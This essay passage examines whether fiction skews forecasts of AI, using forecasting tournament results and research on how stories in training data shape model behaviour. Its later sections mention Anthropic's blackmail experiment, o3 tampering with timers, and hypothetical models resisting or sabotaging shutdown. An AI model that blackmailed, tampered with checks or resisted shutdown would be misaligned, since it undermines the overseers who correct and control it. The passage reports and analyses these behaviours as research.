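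Luu thought Kurzweil went wrong by "rounding up" the evidence for accelerating growth. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The worldwide increase was about 0.3 years per year, and much of that came from poorer countries catching up.

The forecasters who did better in Luu's review knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes. But the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones. Someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen can have a high hit rate and still miss every important change.

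### Scoring the stories themselves

Arb never scored the writers' fiction, so its study is evidence about what these men thought, not about whether their plots come true. Scoring the plots would be much harder. The computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* converses fluently, as computers now do, but the film also shows a crewed voyage to Jupiter in 2001, which never took place. A scorer could judge the film right by counting only the conversation as a prediction, or wrong by counting only the voyage.

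The choice of a film's main prediction also tends to depend on what has happened since. Before chatbots worked, few people would have listed fluent conversation as the main prediction in *2001*. Someone scoring the 169 films in Andrew Maynard's collection would need people to list each film's claims without knowing which had come true, perhaps by using only films about technologies they know nothing about. They would still have to guess whether the director meant a claim seriously.

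A Scientific American report card on Asimov's 1964 predictions concluded that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. If films and novels had given forecasters the same habit, we would expect forecasters to overestimate how quickly AI advances, but the best recent test found that they underestimated it.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast events in the near and distant future and tried to change one another's minds. On average, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

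By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
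| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures provide likelihood ratios for the two groups' views of AI. On each test, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same very rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence for the experts' view is much weaker than that.

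The experts may also have done better because they generally expected faster progress. That expectation made their forecasts about green technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

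Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

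The correlations between accuracy on these near-term questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the tournament isn't evidence that good forecasters fear AI, or that they don't. It was also a weak test, because many of the 38 questions were about subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI.

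The tournament's forecasters expected too little of machines on all four tests. This counts against the suggestion, often made by critics of hype, that science fiction makes people expect too much of them. Films could still have raised the forecasters' estimates, which might have been even lower otherwise. The results also don't show that anyone underestimated the danger, because a model can become very good at mathematics without becoming hard to control.

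### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a second project, which the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why some people are so much more worried about AI than others. Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

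The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of even this change came from outside the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

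Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups expected similar technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would come next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

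Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. People shouldn't expect a crux to raise or lower their estimate on average, because if they did, they should change it now. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 25%.

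One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Waiting until 2100 wouldn't do much more to settle the disagreement. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favour will be only about 1.25, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%.

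The remaining disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden extinction would be very surprising. The concerned group pointed out that on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived, and reasoned that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous for those already there. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations.

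Neither picture comes from a story, so both groups' reasons would pass the removal test. But nobody asked the participants about their reading, and a lifetime of films could affect which of two historical analogies they find more convincing. The institute suspects that personality also matters. Social circles probably matter too, because 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI.

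### The expert panel

The institute now questions a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month to track opinions as AI improves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040.

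If AI does this before the deadline, a forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16, whether it happens in the first year or the fifteenth, so the score can't show whether she misjudged the pace of progress. Asking for separate probabilities by 2026, 2030 and 2040 would measure that better.

The experts' estimates of catastrophe are much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions about disasters that kill more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates from May and June 2026. The experts put the chance of such a disaster caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the chance of one from any cause at 10% by 2100. None of these figures includes a takeover in which most people survive, so they can't be compared directly with estimates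 of existential risk.

Asking people the same question repeatedly should reveal more than any single answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat of a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. If someone raises her estimate after AI does something she thought unlikely, she is treating her belief as open to evidence. If nothing changes her estimate for five years, it may rest on something other than evidence.

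In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that respondents had probably misread one long question, which mixed up how fast they thought AI would progress with how accurate they thought the panel would be. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

AI systems now also make these forecasts. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In September, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions,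 which are about how likely one event is if another happens.

The four models' estimates could be distorted in the same ways as people's, because the models learned from text that included novels, film reviews and alarming headlines. They learned from much of the same text, so they probably share many of the same distortions.

### Stories in the training data

Unlike a weather forecast, a story about AI can change the thing it describes. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and its makers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. If most of the stories it learned from show an AI fighting to avoid being switched off, a fight may be the most likely continuation when a user describes an AI about to be switched off.

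In 2026 Anthropic linked its models' bad behaviour to text that portrays AI as evil. This explanation would fit the company's 2025 blackmail experiment, which had a thriller-like set-up. Anthropic also has a reason to prefer it, because it puts some of the blame on novelists and film studios. Even if the explanation fits that experiment, researchers still need to test it by changing the text and seeing whether the models' behaviour changes.

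Tice and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their score on a measure of misbehaviour from 45% to 9%. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

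This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. It is weaker evidence about films, because the added documents were synthetic and Tice and colleagues were interested in all discussion of AI, including technical warnings as well as fiction. A research paper explaining why an AI might deceive its makers could have the same effect as a screenplay about an AI that does. The models were also much smaller than the ones companies now sell.

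Kutasov and colleagues tested remedies on older versions of Claude in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits.

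Even if good stories improve a model's behaviour, it doesn't follow that bad stories had spoiled it. A remedy can work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for headaches. The model's misbehaviour might have come from stories, from training that rewarded high scores, or from both, and good stories could help in each case. Tice and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the cause because it also added the bad text.

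Many dangerous AI behaviours don't depend on stories. For example, the model o3 tampered with timers, which hardly any novels are about, so replacing every pessimistic robot film with an optimistic one would probably not have prevented it.

### Inventors who read fiction

Human inventors read stories too. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which countries destroy cities with "atomic bombs". The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. The next year he worked out that if an atom split by one neutron emitted two more, the process could sustain itself and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

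Someone who in 1920 expected atomic bombs because of Wells's novel was right, and the novel may have helped bring them about. But Wells doesn't deserve most of the credit. The chemists who split uranium in 1938 weren't working from his novel, and if Szilard had never read it, somebody else would very likely have thought of the chain reaction within a few years.

Wells took the idea from a book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who understood how much energy atoms contain. This made the novel better evidence than most fiction, as Willis Ware's advice did for *WarGames*. A reader in 1920 who knew where the idea came from had some reason to take the bombs seriously, but the vividness of the explosions alone was no reason to.

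Other cases are harder to interpret. Jack Cover, who invented the Taser, named it after the electric rifle in a 1911 adventure novel about Tom Swift, a boy inventor. The name shows that Cover remembered the book, but he might have built the same weapon without it and called it something else. Inventors and journalists also like to report such links, but they rarely report that a device resembles nothing in fiction.

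Patent records would allow a better test. Researchers could match each gadget in a popular series with a similar technology that the series didn't show, then compare how many patents inventors filed for each group before and after the broadcast. If patents for both groups grew at the same rate before the broadcast, but patents for the gadgets grew faster afterward, the series might be the reason. The researchers would still have to rule out that the writers had picked technologies in which patenting was about to increase anyway. They could check whether experts already expected faster growth for the gadgets than for their matches when the writers finished each script.

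### Right because of the story

Suppose a woman has watched many films about machine revolt and believes that any new AI model has a 10% chance of trying to sabotage its own shutdown during testing. She thinks this is because a machine that becomes conscious will want to live. The chance is 10%, but only because the models learned from the plots of those films. Without the plots, it would be 2%. About ten out of a hundred models attempt sabotage, so her estimate is well calibrated even though her explanation is wrong.

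Her predictions are accurate, but for the wrong reason. If a company removes the plots from its training text and the chance for its next model drops to 2%, she will still say 10%, because her account of conscious machines doesn't depend on training text. An engineer who also said 10%, but knew about the effect of the stories, would lower his estimate. An investigator can test for this difference by asking what would make the prediction fail, then looking for cases where that condition holds.

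A film about a machine revolt normally has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is barely evidence that machines are dangerous. But if such films help to make machines dangerous, the engineer should raise his estimate of the danger a little when he learns that thousands of them exist. How much he should raise it depends on the results of experiments like the one by Tice and colleagues. One more film should hardly change his estimate, because a model learns from so much else.

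The technical argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on predicts that an AI would resist shutdown. The theory that models copy stories predicts the same, so a single case of resistance would do little to show which is right. To test them, researchers could train a capable model on text with no mention of AI resisting its makers, then give it a goal and threaten to switch it off. Resistance would support the technical argument, while obedience would support the theory about stories. Removing every relevant example from the text would be difficult, because novels and history books also describe people resisting being killed.

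Hopeful stories can come true in the same way. If training on stories about kind machines makes models kinder, an enthusiast who expected friendly AI because of *Star Trek* might turn out to be right because models were trained on such stories. The stories would still have misled him, since he would have been just as confident if AI companies had trained their models only on horror films.

Stories can also help prevent what they predict. After *WarGames* and Reagan's question, the government tightened the security of its computers. If this stopped a break-in, someone who had expected it now looks wrong, although the expectation was reasonable and may have helped to prevent it. The same will be true of AI if frightening stories lead companies and governments to take precautions that work. Forecasters can partly protect themselves by giving one probability for what happens if people act on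 the warning and another for what happens if they don't, although only the one whose condition is met can be scored.
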